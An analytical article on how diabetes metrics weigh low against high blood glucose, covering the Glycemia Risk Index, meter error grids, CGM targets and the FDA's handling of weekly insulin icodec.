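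The 0.95 correlation is with an average of 22 opinions. A correlation that high would be impossible if the averages were mostly noise, but a stable average can still hide disagreement. If half the clinicians ranked a tracing first in its block and the other half ranked it last, its average rank would fall in the middle, where none of them had placed it. The paper covers agreement between individual clinicians in a supplement, not in the main text.

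The weight of 3.0 on serious lows, and the finding that mild lows count for 0.8 as much, also depend mainly on how clinicians reacted to a minority of the tracings. At least half of the 225 tracings had no time below 54 after rounding, three quarters had 1% or less, and the highest figure was 12%. Kovatchev's function separates mild and serious lows more sharply, with a score of 22.5 at 50 and about 12 at 62.

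A percentile is also only a rank. A GRI of 80 means roughly that clinicians would rank the tracing worse than 80% of this set, but it doesn't mean twice the harm of a 40. A different set, such as tracings only from people on automated pumps, would spread the percentiles differently and might well yield different weights.

Klonoff and colleagues checked how clinicians scale the measures by asking 80 experts to divide each of the seven into ten zones from worst to best. They then repeated the regression with zones in place of raw percentages. The results were similar, so they kept the raw percentages, which were simpler. The check makes it less likely that the weights are an artifact of the units, but it can't show that the experts are right.

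### The leap of faith

A formula can predict what clinicians think and still fail to predict what happens to patients. Klonoff and colleagues call this their most important limitation. Michael Kohn, a co-author and epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Healio, "If the clinician's rankings are right, then the formula is right." He called the step from rankings to outcomes that matter to patients a "leap of faith".

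Other research has linked time in range to long-term complications, and the GRI correlates with time in range at −0.91, so the researchers expect the GRI to track complications too. This is a fair argument for how the index scores high glucose, but not for how it scores low glucose, because time in range was unrelated to time below 70 in the same data. The argument therefore leaves the weight on lows untested, and that weight is what the GRI adds to time in range.

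Several groups have since compared the GRI with physical signs of damage. Torimoto, Okada and colleagues (*Association of Glycaemia Risk Index With Indices of Atherosclerosis*, 2025) studied 999 people with type 2 diabetes in Japan, of whom about 600 had ultrasound scans of the neck arteries and 445 had a test of arterial stiffness. The GRI was not associated with the thickness of the artery wall. A higher GRI was associated with stiffer arteries and with wall tissue that looked fattier on the scan, even after adjustment for HbA1c, blood pressure, smoking and many other factors.

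The effects were small. *Correction to “Association of Glycaemia Risk Index With Indices of Atherosclerosis”* (2025) replaced the figures in the abstract, one of which had the wrong sign. With the corrected figure, a GRI ten points higher is associated with a pulse wave about 32 cm/s faster, compared with an average speed of 1,706 cm/s (a faster pulse wave means a stiffer artery).

In China, Zhao, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Association between glycemia risk index and carotid intima-media thickness*, did find a correlation of 0.42 between the GRI and artery wall thickness in 450 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Several things in the paper call for caution. The abstract gives an odds ratio of 7.2 for the highest quarter of GRI scores, but the results table gives the same number as a regression coefficient, which is a different quantity. The paper also reports that the GRI identified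 thickened arteries much better than HbA1c or time in range did, but the comparison used the full range of GRI scores and reduced each of the other measures to a yes or no at a fixed cut-off, which discards most of their information. The tables give every group a median kidney filtration rate of 14 mL/min, which is close to kidney failure, although the study excluded people with severe organ disease.

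Di Martino, Angelino and colleagues (2025), in *The Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) as a Biomarker for Subclinical Endothelial Dysfunction*, studied 132 adults with type 1 diabetes in Naples, about half of them under 25. They counted endothelial progenitor cells, which help repair the lining of blood vessels. People with a higher GRI had fewer of some types of these cells, while HbA1c was not associated with any type. The counts did not fall steadily from the best GRI zone to the worst, and the best zone held only ten people.

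All three studies measured glucose and blood vessels at about the same time, so none of them can show that a high GRI came before the vessel damage. They also provide little evidence about how much weight lows should get relative to highs. In the Japanese group, the average time below 54 mg/dL was 0.3%, and half the participants had a hypoglycemia component of 0.1 or less, so for most of them the GRI was effectively a measure of high glucose. A similar association would probably have appeared if the weight on lows had been 1 or 10.

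A large study that followed people on CGM for years could settle the weights inside each component. It could show how much an hour below 54 raises the chance of a severe episode compared with an hour at 60, and how much an hour above 250 adds to the risk of retinopathy compared with an hour at 200. The ratio of 3.0 to 1.6 between the components would still be a matter of judgement, because no trial can determine how bad a seizure is relative to a damaged retina. Clinicians are reasonable people to ask for that judgement, as long as readers know that the score depends on it.

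### Keeping the two parts visible

Klonoff and colleagues answer part of the objection. They recommend calculating the two components separately and showing them on a chart, with hypoglycemia on the horizontal axis and hyperglycemia on the vertical. Healio quotes Kohn's reason: the two parts are "actionable" because a clinician needs to know whether to change the treatment to prevent lows or highs.

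Two people in the paper, both with type 1 diabetes and on injections, show why the chart helps. One had no lows but spent only 31% of the time in range. The other spent 55% in range, but also 8% below 54 mg/dL and 7% between 54 and 69, or more than three and a half hours of low glucose a day. Their GRI scores were 76 and 75. The first needs more or better-timed insulin, and the second needs protection from lows before anything else. A list sorted by GRI would put them next to each other, but the chart puts them far apart.

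The chart still contains the exchange rate. Diagonal lines divide it into five zones from A (best) to E (worst), and the slope of those lines is the ratio of 3.0 to 1.6. Anyone who looks only at the zones is back to using the single number. Busy clinics are likely to do this, because sorting patients is one of the main uses the developers propose.

### When high glucose swamps the score

High glucose can dominate the GRI, as it does Kovatchev's and Magni's functions, because most people with diabetes spend far more time high than low. Alzubaidi, El Enezi and colleagues calculated the GRI for 147 children with type 1 diabetes in Saudi Arabia (*Association of the Glycemia Risk Index With Glycemic Metrics and Sensor Usage*, 2025). Children who spent more time below 70 tended to have a lower (better) GRI (r = −0.24), and time below 54 had no relation to the score.

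Alzubaidi and colleagues found this unexpected, and suggested that families were trading extreme highs and lows for milder ones. A simpler explanation is that these children's GRI was in effect a measure of highs, and the children with the fewest highs were the ones with some lows. On average, the children spent 62% of their time above 180 and less than 3% below 70. Highs added about 81 points to the average score and lows about 7. The study assessed each child only once, so it can't show whether anyone's score improved as their lows increased.

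The cap makes this worse. It lowers the average from about 88 to the published 81.5. At least a quarter of the children scored the full 100, so additional lows would not change their GRI.

In Spain, Pérez-López, Férnandez-Velasco and colleagues found something similar in 202 people with type 1 diabetes (*Impact of glucose variability on the assessment of the glycemia risk index*, 2023). The children had a better average GRI than the adults (48.0 against 56.8), despite a higher hypoglycemia component (7.1 against 5.0). Many clinicians might agree with this ranking, because the children had far fewer highs and most of their extra low time was in the milder band. But Klonoff and colleagues had warned against using the GRI for children until someone had validated it for them, since all 225 original tracings came from adults.

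A randomised trial gives the GRI a fairer test. *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults* (Pylov, Sterner Isaksson and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the Swedish GOLD trial, in which adults with type 1 diabetes on injections spent 26 weeks with a CGM and 26 weeks with finger-prick testing, in random order. Among the 125 people with usable data, the average GRI was 67.3 with finger-pricks and 57.7 with a CGM. The effect size, which is the average change divided by the spread between people, was 0.53 for the GRI and 0.19 for time in range.

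Pylov and colleagues, who include Klonoff, take this as a sign that the GRI responds better to treatment. It does respond better than time in range, because the CGM mainly reduced lows, which barely affect time in range. But time below 54 alone had an effect size of 0.64, so adding the highs diluted the effect. An index with a heavier weight on lows would have looked even more responsive, so responsiveness in a trial that mostly prevented lows can't show whether 3.0 is the right weight.

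On average, the fall in lows accounted for more than half of the improvement in GRI between the two periods. But from person to person, the change in GRI was closely related to the change in time above 180 (r = 0.85) and hardly at all to the change in time below 70 (r = 0.11). A clinician who sees one patient's GRI drop by ten points should therefore guess that the patient's highs improved.

### Weights that the authors chose, and weights that nobody asked for

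Some composite scores set their weights without a panel of clinicians. Williams and colleagues describe the continuous glucose monitoring index (COGI), which runs from 0 to 100 and gives 50% of its weight to time in range, 35% to time below 70 and 15% to the standard deviation. These percentages alone don't fix an exchange rate between the components, because that also depends on how much time below 70 it takes to lose all 35 points. If the limit were 5% of the day, each percentage point of time below 70 would lower the score by 7 points, and if it were 15%, by about 2.3. COGI also counts lows twice, since time below 70 is time out of range as well.

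The hypoglycemia-A1c score grades treatments instead of patients, combining the change in HbA1c with the rate of severe hypoglycemia and the change in that rate. These measures are closer to real harm than bands of sensor readings, because a severe episode is itself an injury and the DCCT linked HbA1c to eye, kidney and nerve damage. Its designers still chose how to combine them. A score of 75 or more counts as good to excellent, a cut-off that Williams and colleagues describe as "arbitrarily assigned".

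The Q-Score, another CGM index, falls between the two approaches. Three diabetes specialists sorted CGM profiles into five grades from very good to poor, and the developers used these to set the boundaries between grades. *Q-Score* describes the gradings as subjective and reports that the three specialists were consistent with each other. Their agreement is weak evidence of how the wider profession would grade the profiles, and even weaker evidence of how patients will fare.

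GRADE's developers asked diabetes professionals, and Klonoff and colleagues asked clinicians who read a lot of CGM data, but neither asked patients, who live with both harms and may weigh them quite differently. A bus driver, or someone who lives alone, may accept more hours at 200 mg/dL to avoid any chance of a seizure from low glucose, while someone whose retina is already damaged may prefer the opposite. Doctors may also lean towards avoiding lows because a severe low, unlike kidney failure, can often be traced to a dose they prescribed.

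Discrete choice experiments are a standard way for health economists to measure such preferences. People choose repeatedly between two imaginary treatments, for example one that lowers HbA1c by half a point and one that prevents one severe low a year. Researchers use the choices to estimate how much of one benefit people would give up for the other. This trade-off rate is the same kind of quantity as the GRI's ratio of 3.0 to 1.6.

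The GOLD data hint that the clinicians' weights may not match patients' experience. Participants filled in questionnaires about treatment satisfaction, well-being, distress and fear of lows, and Pylov and colleagues found no significant correlation between the change in a person's GRI and the change in any of these. This evidence is weak because questionnaires are noisy, 125 people is a small group, and well-being depends on much besides glucose.

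With separate components, a patient can at least apply different weights. Of the two people on injections with scores of 76 and 75, the first had no lows, so that score stays at 76 whatever the weight on lows. The second person's score rises to 95 if the weight is raised from 3.0 to 4.5, and drops to 55 if it is lowered to 1.5.

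## Grading a wrong reading by the harm it would cause

Every index so far is calculated as if the glucose readings were correct. But meters and sensors make errors, and errors of the same size can cause very different amounts of harm. If a meter shows 200 mg/dL when the true value is 50, the person thinks their glucose is high and injects insulin during a dangerous low. If the meter shows 250 when the true value is 400, the error is also 150 mg/dL, but the person still injects insulin, though too little, and can inject more after the next test.

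Ordinary accuracy statistics don't reflect this difference. According to Clarke (2012), in *Blood Glucose Monitoring in Paediatric Patients*, a meter's readings can correlate closely with laboratory values over the whole range but differ markedly from them in the low range, where accuracy matters most.

### Five zones

William Clarke and colleagues at the University of Virginia introduced the error grid in *Evaluating clinical accuracy of systems for self-monitoring of blood glucose* (1987). It judges a wrong number by what a person would do on believing it, which is also a sensible way to judge a wrong answer from an AI system. The grid assumes that people aim for 70 to 180 mg/dL and treat any reading outside that range. It then sorts each pair of true and measured values into one of five zones:

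- **A:** The reading is within 20% of the true value, or both are below 70. The treatment would be right.
- **B:** The reading is more than 20% off, but the treatment would do little harm.
- **C:** The person would overcorrect and might push their glucose out of the target range.
- **D:** The reading is in the target range, but the true value is below 70 or above 240. The person would do nothing when they needed treatment.
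- **E:** The reading is above 180 when the true value is below 70, or below 70 when the true value is above 240. The person would do the opposite of what they needed.

The three errors below are all 130 mg/dL, yet they fall into three different zones.

| True value | Reading | What the person does | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 270 | Injects insulin, but too little | B |
| 300 | 170 | Leaves a high untreated | D |
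| 55 | 185 | Injects insulin during a low | E |

The zones have sharp borders, so when the true value is 50, a reading of 180 falls in zone D, because 180 is still on target, but a reading of 181 falls in zone E. *Error Grid Analysis* (Benesch, 2017) lists three common criticisms of the grid: only five experts drew it, it doesn't distinguish between type 1 and type 2 diabetes, and some zones touch when they should not. For example, a reading of 179 with a true value of 71 is in zone B, but a reading of 181 with a true value of 69 is in zone E.

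Low-side and high-side mistakes also get the same letter. In zone E, someone who injects insulin at a true value of 60 may have a seizure within hours, while someone who drinks juice at a true value of 250 will probably just spend longer with high glucose. A later letter doesn't always mean a worse error, either. If the true value is 120 and the meter shows 250, the error is in zone C, but enough insulin to bring 250 down to normal could be very dangerous at 120. Many doctors would worry less about the untreated 300 in zone D.

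Clarke reports that every device in the original work had at least 94% of its readings in zones A and B combined. A person who tests four times a day on a device at 94% would still get a reading in one of the other zones about every four days.

### Polling more clinicians

Parkes, Slatin and colleagues (2000), in *A new consensus error grid to evaluate the clinical significance of inaccuracies*, asked 100 diabetes experts to sort errors into five risk categories, once for type 1 and once for type 2. According to Benesch, the team averaged the experts' grids in steps of 10 mg/dL and smoothed the borders so that no zone skips over another. The type 1 and type 2 grids were very similar.

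The Parkes grid has no zone E for readings that are too low. Clarke's grid puts eating sugar when blood sugar is already high in the worst category, but on average the experts behind the Parkes grid did not. Parkes and colleagues also applied the type 1 grid to home readings from 152 patients. It rated 98.6% of the readings clinically acceptable, while Clarke's grid rated 95% of the same readings acceptable.

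A third grid, *The surveillance error grid* (Klonoff, Lias and colleagues, 2014), replaced the zones with a continuous score based on the opinions of 206 clinicians. *Computing the Surveillance Error Grid Analysis* (Kovatchev, Wakeman and Breton, 2014) explains the steps. Each clinician considered two of four imaginary patients, giving 412 responses. For each patient, the clinician listed the glucose ranges that called for emergency treatment of a low, sugar by mouth, no action, insulin (or exercise and less food), and emergency treatment of a high. The clinician then rated, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme), the risk of taking the action that the reading suggested when the true value called for another.

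The developers averaged all the responses for every pair of whole numbers from 20 to 600 mg/dL, which gave 581 × 581, or 337,561, risk scores. The scores change gradually from one pair to the next partly because clinicians put their borders in different places. Averaging hides this disagreement, as it does in the GRI's rankings.

The clinicians' action boundaries hardly differed between type 1 and type 2 diabetes, or between patients who used insulin and those who did not, so the developers published one grid for everyone. Their software also counts readings that are too high separately from those that are too low, which distinguishes the risk of causing or missing low blood sugar from the risk of causing or missing high blood sugar.

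*The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* (2024) describes the newest version. A group of 89 experts straightened the borders of the surveillance grid and went back to five zones, the same for meters and CGMs. In data from 18 meters, 2.6% of readings moved between zones A and B, in equal numbers each way, so the zone totals stayed the same.

The group also began to grade trends. A CGM shows an arrow for the direction and speed of change, and people use it when they choose a dose. Suppose a sensor correctly reads 100 but shows a steady arrow while glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute. The reading is in zone A, but at that rate the person will be at 70 in ten minutes. The group's new matrix compares the sensor's trend with the true trend and sorts the error into one of five risk categories. It therefore accounts for the direction in which glucose is moving, one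 of the things the LBGI and HBGI ignore.

| Grid | Raters | How they combined the judgements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, 1987 | 5 experts | One shared set of rules | Five zones |
| Parkes, 2000 | 100 experts | Averaged, then smoothed | Five zones, separately for type 1 and type 2 |
| Surveillance, 2014 | 206 clinicians | Averaged 412 responses | Score from 0 to 4 |
| Diabetes Technology Society, 2024 | 89 experts | Redrew the surveillance grid with straight borders | Five zones, plus five trend categories |

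All four grids assume a patient with diabetes. In congenital hyperinsulinism, the pancreas releases too much insulin, so the main danger is untreated low blood sugar. British specialists built a grid for this disease in *The hypoglycaemia error grid*, averaging their own risk ratings over 10,000 pairs of values between 0 and 180 mg/dL. No grid exists for newborns, and *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* warns that the existing grids may set the wrong accuracy standard for newborns' meters.

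### The rare, worst error

The current international standard for meters requires 95% of readings to be within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value when that value is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% of it otherwise. Many meters on sale may not meet this standard. In 2017 Klonoff and colleagues at the Diabetes Technology Society reported three studies that tested 18 meters sold in the US against similar limits, using blood from 1,035 people. Only six meters passed all three studies. Abbott, which makes glucose meters, funded the work.

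A second, wider limit requires 99% of readings to fall in zones A and B of the Parkes grid for type 1 diabetes, but the standard sets no limit on how wrong the other 1% can be. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a meter that just met the 95% requirement and found that 3.2% of its readings scored above 0.5 on the surveillance grid. One reading in 3,334 scored above 2.5, in the "great" risk range. That rate is rough because it rests on a single simulated reading, but if a million people tested four times a day, it would mean about 1,200 such readings a day.

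Kovatchev and colleagues propose to class a meter as insufficiently accurate if 3.2% or more of its readings score above 0.5. Because they took this cut-off from the standard, it doesn't establish how much risk patients should accept. Taken literally, it would also fail the simulated meter that just met the standard. They also propose a stricter rule for the worst errors, under which regulators would treat any reading in the great or extreme ranges as a failure and investigate it.

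*Why specifications for allowable glucose meter errors should include 100%* argues that the target for errors such as a reading of 300 when the true value is 30 should be zero. No finite test can prove that a meter meets this target. Even so, it means the manufacturer has to find the cause of even one such reading and can't dismiss it as part of the permitted 1%.

### Teaching a forecaster which errors matter

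The same reasoning can apply to training programs that forecast glucose. These programs usually learn by minimising the mean squared error, the average of (true value − forecast)². If glucose is going to be 60, forecasts of 40 and 80 each have a squared error of 400. The forecast of 40 exaggerates the low but still warns of it, while the forecast of 80 hides it.

Del Favero and colleagues (2012) changed this with a glucose-specific squared error, which multiplies each squared error by a penalty:

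loss = average of (g − ĝ)² × P(g, ĝ)

Here g is the true value and ĝ the forecast. The penalty P follows the logic of Clarke's grid. It is about 1 for most errors and rises smoothly when the forecast overestimates low glucose or underestimates high glucose.

A program trained this way will bias its forecasts. In a made-up case, glucose is equally likely to be 60 or 80, and the penalty doubles the squared error of a forecast that is too high when the true value is 60. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 70 without the penalty and about 67 with it. The lower forecast is useful if it goes straight to an alarm, but less useful if another program doses insulin from it and adds its own safety margin, because the two programs then allow for the same danger twice.

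*Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* uses the surveillance grid only to evaluate forecasts, averaging the grid's scores over all pairs of forecast and true value. The grid is suitable for judging a finished program but would be a poor training objective by itself. Its score is close to zero wherever the forecast and the true value call for the same action, so training on it would do little to teach a program to tell 100 from 130.

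### The same person on two sensors

Device error also affects every score calculated from the readings. In one comparison, 24 people wore two brands of CGM, a FreeStyle Libre and a Dexcom G5, at the same time for a week. Their average time in range was 67.9% on both devices. But their average time below 70 was 7.7% on the Libre and 3.8% on the Dexcom, or about 111 minutes a day against 55. The usual limit for most adults is 4%, so the group average was within the limit on the Dexcom and over it on the Libre. The differences could have led to different treatment advice for about half of the participants.

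By subtraction, time above 180 was 24.4% on the Libre and 28.3% on the Dexcom. Because the GRI weights lows most heavily, its average would still be roughly 3 to 9 points higher on the Libre if both devices split their lows and highs between the milder and more serious bands in the same proportions. By comparison, switching from finger-pricks to a CGM improved the GRI by 9.6 points in the GOLD trial.

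The gap between the two devices can be much larger for an individual than the average. The standard deviation of time below 70 was 7.2 percentage points on the Libre and 2.7 on the Dexcom, so the gap must have varied from person to person with a standard deviation of at least 4.5. If it was 4.5, the Libre would show 8.4 more percentage points of low time for someone one standard deviation above the average gap, which adds 20 to 25 points to the GRI before any offset from fewer highs. Both models are now old, and later ones may agree better, but the comparison is a reason to be careful when reading trends in any patient who has changed brands.

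Sensor accuracy depends on conditions as well as brand. *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring during exercise-related hypoglycemia* compared two sensors at rest and during exercise in people with type 1 diabetes, while researchers controlled their glucose. With exercise, the first-generation FreeStyle Libre had more readings in zone D. When glucose is low, a reading in that zone means the sensor missed the low. The Dexcom G6 did better with exercise than at rest.

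Sensors can also report false lows. When someone lies on a sensor, the pressure reduces the flow of fluid and glucose around it, and the reading can drop sharply until they roll over. Half an hour at a false 50 mg/dL takes up 2.1% of the day. If this happened every night for two weeks, it would add about 6 points to the GRI, even with no real lows. An automated pump that acts on the false reading will cut the insulin, which may cause a real high.

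An error grid can make a sensor look better than its raw errors suggest. In *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring during noncardiac surgery*, the limits expected to contain 95% of the sensor's errors were 46% below the true value and 35% above it. Yet over 98% of readings fell in the low-to-moderate risk ranges of the Diabetes Technology Society grid. Both results can hold because a large error can carry little risk. For example, a sensor that shows 81 when the true value is 150 is 46% off, but Clarke's grid puts the error in zone B because both values are in the target range. The same error could matter much more for a patient on an insulin drip, whose nurse adjusts the dose in small steps.

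### When HbA1c and the sensor disagree

CGM reports usually include an estimate of HbA1c, the glucose management indicator (GMI), which is 3.31 + 0.02392 × average glucose in mg/dL. It often differs from the laboratory result. Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Association of HbA1c and an updated glucose management indicator (uGMI)*, note that it runs too high when average glucose is below about 130 to 140 mg/dL, and that its relation to HbA1c can change over time within the same person. They use a curve in place of the straight line:

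uGMI (%) = 1 / (15.36 / average glucose + 0.0425)

At an average of 120 mg/dL, the old formula gives 6.2% and the new one 5.9%. At 200 they give 8.1% and 8.4%.

A better formula can't remove the differences between people, because hemoglobin collects more glucose in someone whose red cells live longer. Suppose such a person has an average glucose of 140, which the new formula converts to 6.6%, but a laboratory HbA1c of 7.6%. A doctor who sees only the laboratory result may raise the insulin dose, which will give the patient more lows and less benefit than the doctor expects.

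Shah and colleagues tested which number better predicted new retinopathy, using up to seven years of sensor data from 71 adults with type 1 diabetes who developed it and 92 who did not. They calculated how often a randomly chosen person with retinopathy would have a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, where 50% is no better than guessing. The result was 73.3% for the new estimate and 70.4% for HbA1c. With so few people, all from a single centre, that gap is too small to establish which number predicts better. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with Abbott, which also makes CGMs.

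Time below 70 mg/dL separated the two groups about as well as time in range did (69.3% versus 68.2%). This is probably because people who spent more time low also had lower average glucose, which protects the retina. If so, a score fitted only to eye damage would improve with more time spent low.

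## Separate limits instead of one number

All the indices so far must set how much lows count relative to highs, and no study has shown what that ratio should be. Doctors can avoid part of the problem by capping the time a patient spends low and then reducing the highs as far as the cap allows. An international panel of doctors, researchers and people with diabetes set numerical targets for this approach in February 2019, and the American Diabetes Association and its European counterpart endorsed them.

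### Lows first, then time in range

*Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019) gives the panel's targets as shares of CGM readings. High-risk people include those with kidney disease, heart disease or cognitive decline, and those who depend on a carer.

| | Most adults with diabetes | Older or high-risk people |
|---|---|---|
| In range (70 to 180) | over 70% | over 50% |
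| Below 70 | under 4% (about 1 hour a day) | under 1% (15 minutes) |
| Below 54 | under 1% (15 minutes) | none set |
| Above 180 | under 25% (6 hours) | none set |
| Above 250 | under 5% (1 hour 12 minutes) | under 10% (2 hours 24 minutes) |

A patient who is over the limit for lows should bring them down before working on any other target. In engineering terms, the limit on lows is a constraint and time in range is the objective.

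Suppose a CGM shows 65% of readings in range, 32.5% between 181 and 250, and 2.5% between 54 and 69. The GRI is 32 whoever the patient is. For a healthy 40-year-old, the lows are within the limit but time in range is too low, so the doctor would try to bring down the highs, perhaps with more insulin. For an 80-year-old in a care home, time in range is high enough but the lows are more than double the limit, so the doctor would probably cut the insulin.

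Separate limits still imply an exchange rate between lows and highs. Up to 4% of the day below 70 mg/dL, a minute of low glucose counts the same as a minute of high glucose, since each takes one minute out of the range. Beyond 4%, no gain in time in range can make up for the extra lows, even though 3.9% and 4.1% differ by only three minutes a day. Two patients can meet every target, one with 78% in range and 3.5% below 70, the other with 77% in range and 0.5% below 70. A literal reading of the rule favors the first record for its extra point in range, although it contains 43 more minutes of low glucose a day. The second has the better GRI (19 against 23, if all the lows and highs are mild).

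Battelino and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had run long-term trials linking CGM measures to patients' outcomes. The best evidence for the 70 to 180 range came from the DCCT, where participants measured their glucose by fingerstick seven times on certain days. In that data, each 10-percentage-point fall in time in range was associated with a 64% higher rate of worsening retinopathy, and readings below 70 and 54 were associated with a higher risk of severe hypoglycemia. Neither result justifies a limit of exactly 4%. The panel also based the type 1 targets on what early automated pumps could achieve, so the limits partly reflect the equipment available in 2019. Several makers of sensors, pumps and insulin helped fund the congress that convened the panel.

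The strictest limits also apply to the least reliable measurement. Two weeks of CGM data predict three months of average glucose well, but they predict lows less well in type 1 diabetes, and Battelino and colleagues suggest that judging lows may take four weeks of data. Switching sensor brands can also move a patient across the 4% limit.

### Why time in range fails on its own

Many clinicians use time in range as their single guide to how well a patient is doing. But in the glucose tracings used to develop the GRI, Klonoff and colleagues found that time in range had almost no correlation with time below 70 mg/dL (r = 0.01) and a strong negative correlation with time above 250 mg/dL (r = −0.91). Nearly all the differences in time in range between people therefore come from the highs.

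A person who tried only to raise time in range could therefore end up with more lows. Suppose a patient spends 65% of the time in range, 33% slightly high and 2% slightly low, and a larger insulin dose changes this to 71%, 24% and 5%. Time in range now meets the 70% goal, but the patient spends 72 minutes a day below 70 mg/dL instead of 29, which breaks the limit on lows. The GRI is 31.2 before and after. Whether the larger dose counts as an improvement depends on which of the three rules the doctor follows.

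Studies of long-term complications can't correct this fault, because most of them measure only the slow harm. *Complications of Diabetes and Metrics of Glycemic Management* (Yapanis, James and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 34 studies and found links between low time in range and every type of complication studied. Thirty of the studies measured glucose and complications at about the same time, and only 663 of the roughly 20,850 participants had type 1 diabetes. *Time in range and complications of diabetes* (Bezerra, Neves and colleagues, 2023) studied 161 adults with type 1 in Porto. After adjustment for age, blood pressure and other factors, each extra 10 percentage points of time in range was associated with 37% lower odds of eye, kidney or nerve complications. Time below 70 mg/dL was not associated with them, as one would expect, since examinations for these complications don't detect fast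 harms such as seizures.

### The case for one number

The main argument for a single score is that it takes less of a clinician's attention. Each of the seven measures on a standard CGM report has its own target, and Klonoff and colleagues point out that a change that improves one may worsen another, so they rarely all improve together. A single number shows at a glance whether the patient is doing better than three months ago. A trial also needs one main result, chosen in advance, because researchers who can pick among seven will usually find one that favours their product.

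Limits are also poor at ranking patients. Someone with 4.5% of readings below 70 and someone with 12% both fail, but the second needs help much sooner. A clinic could rank patients without a formula by first calling everyone over the limit for lows, in order of time below 54, and then everyone else, in order of time above 250. But lows would then always take priority, so a patient slightly over the limit would be called before one who spends most of the day above 250 and may be heading for ketoacidosis. The clinic would need an exception for extreme highs.

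The people who built the indices treat the two approaches as compatible. Kovatchev and Rodbard both sat on the 2019 panel, which cut an earlier list of 14 core measures to ten for everyday use and dropped the LBGI and HBGI. Both men also co-authored the GRI paper, along with Battelino and Danne. It is reasonable to use a score to decide which patient's record to open first, and the separate limits to decide what to do for that patient.

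### Weekly insulin in type 1 diabetes

Drug regulators also keep the two harms apart. A company testing a new insulin usually compares it with an existing one and adjusts the doses in both groups towards the same glucose target. This makes HbA1c similar almost by design, so the company only has to show that its insulin is noninferior on HbA1c, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Regulators look at hypoglycemia separately and then decide whether the insulin is acceptable overall.

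Insulin icodec, from Novo Nordisk, shows how separate limits work when the two results conflict. It is a basal insulin, the slow background kind that most people inject daily, but it lasts long enough to inject once a week. The ONWARDS 6 trial randomly assigned 582 adults with type 1 diabetes to weekly icodec or daily degludec, an established basal insulin. Both groups also injected fast-acting insulin at meals.

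Nguyen (2024), in *BLA 761326 Insulin Icodec*, presented the US Food and Drug Administration's analysis to its outside advisers. The difference in HbA1c after 26 weeks was 0.06 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.16), well inside the margin of 0.3. The hypoglycemia rates in the table come from a review, *The Basis for Weekly Insulin Therapy*.

| | Icodec, weekly | Degludec, daily |
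|---|---|---|
| HbA1c at 26 weeks | 7.15% | 7.10% |
| Time in range, weeks 22 to 26 | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Lows below 54 or severe, per person-year, to week 26 | 19.9 | 10.4 |
| People with a serious hypoglycemic event | 9 of 290 | 3 of 292 |

The two insulins look much the same on HbA1c or time in range alone. But icodec nearly doubled the rate of dangerous lows, and six of the nine people with serious events lost consciousness at least once. The trial excluded people who no longer notice their lows and people with repeated severe ones, so the risk in ordinary use could be higher.

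Finger-pricks and sensors both show more lows on icodec than on degludec, but the size of the increase differs. The FDA put the rate 80% higher on icodec over 57 weeks, while the participants' sensors recorded only about 25% more episodes below 54 mg/dL (29,152 versus 23,344). Part of the difference could be because everyone in the trial knew which insulin they were taking, and people who worry about a new insulin may confirm more of their lows with a finger-prick.

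The lows clustered on days two to four after the injection, when icodec acts most strongly. Novo Nordisk modelled several ways of reducing them. Adjusting the weekly dose according to glucose on those days cut the predicted rate from 21.2 to 14.7 episodes per person-year, but raised the estimated HbA1c from 7.20% to 7.76%. That is about 12 fewer episodes a year for each extra percentage point of HbA1c. Cutting mealtime insulin by 30% on those days did much better in the model, with 12.8 episodes and an HbA1c of 7.26%. The FDA objected that no trial had tested whether patients could follow a different mealtime dose on certain days of the week without making mistakes.

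Icodec's advantage was convenience. In type 1 diabetes it reduces injections only from 28 a week to 22, because patients still need the mealtime ones, and the FDA said nobody knew whether this would help people keep to their treatment. Before the trial, the FDA had warned the company that meeting the HbA1c margin would not be enough. It had also recommended a third group on twice-weekly icodec, but the trial did not include one.

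In May 2024, FDA advisers voted 7 to 4 that the benefits of icodec, a once-weekly insulin, did not outweigh the risks in type 1 diabetes (Healio, *FDA committee rejects recommending once-weekly insulin for approval in type 1 diabetes*, 2024). The FDA turned down the application that July, citing both manufacturing and the type 1 use. It approved icodec for adults with type 2 in March 2026 and for children with type 2 aged 10 and over in October (Steinzor, *FDA Extends Once-Weekly Insulin to Youth With Type 2 Diabetes*, 2026). In September 2026 it approved a second weekly insulin, efsitora, also for adults with type 2 (Bellini, *Diabetes Dialogue*, 2026).

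Canada, the EU and the UK decided differently, and all approved icodec for both types of diabetes in 2024, according to Close Concerns' *Novo Nordisk’s Awiqli (once-weekly insulin icodec) receives FDA approval*. Keeping the harms apart made it easy to see what the regulators disagreed about, but it did not settle how many extra lows a more convenient insulin is worth.

### Composite and ranked outcomes

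Some trials combine the two harms by counting the people who avoid both. A typical composite endpoint is the share of people who reach an HbA1c under 7% without any low below 54 mg/dL or severe episode. *Pharmacological and Benefit-Risk Profile of Once-Weekly Basal Insulin Administration (Icodec)* reports that 26% of the icodec group and 25% of the daily insulin group achieved this in ONWARDS 4, a trial of 582 people with type 2 diabetes who also took mealtime insulin. The rates of lows were also almost identical (5.64 and 5.62 per person-year), which helps to explain why the decision was easier for type 2.

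The composite is easy to understand, but it discards most of the information. A person with an HbA1c of 7.1% and no lows and a person with an HbA1c of 10% who had a coma both count as failures. So does a person with a perfect HbA1c and a single glucose reading of 53 mg/dL. In ONWARDS 6, only 42% of the icodec group and 45% of the degludec group got below 7%, so most participants would have failed even without any lows.

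The win ratio, common in heart trials, ranks outcomes instead of adding them. Researchers compare every patient on the new treatment with every patient on the old one. They look at the worst outcome first and move to the next worst only if the two patients tie. The win ratio is the number of pairs in which the patient on the new treatment did better, divided by the number in which that patient did worse.

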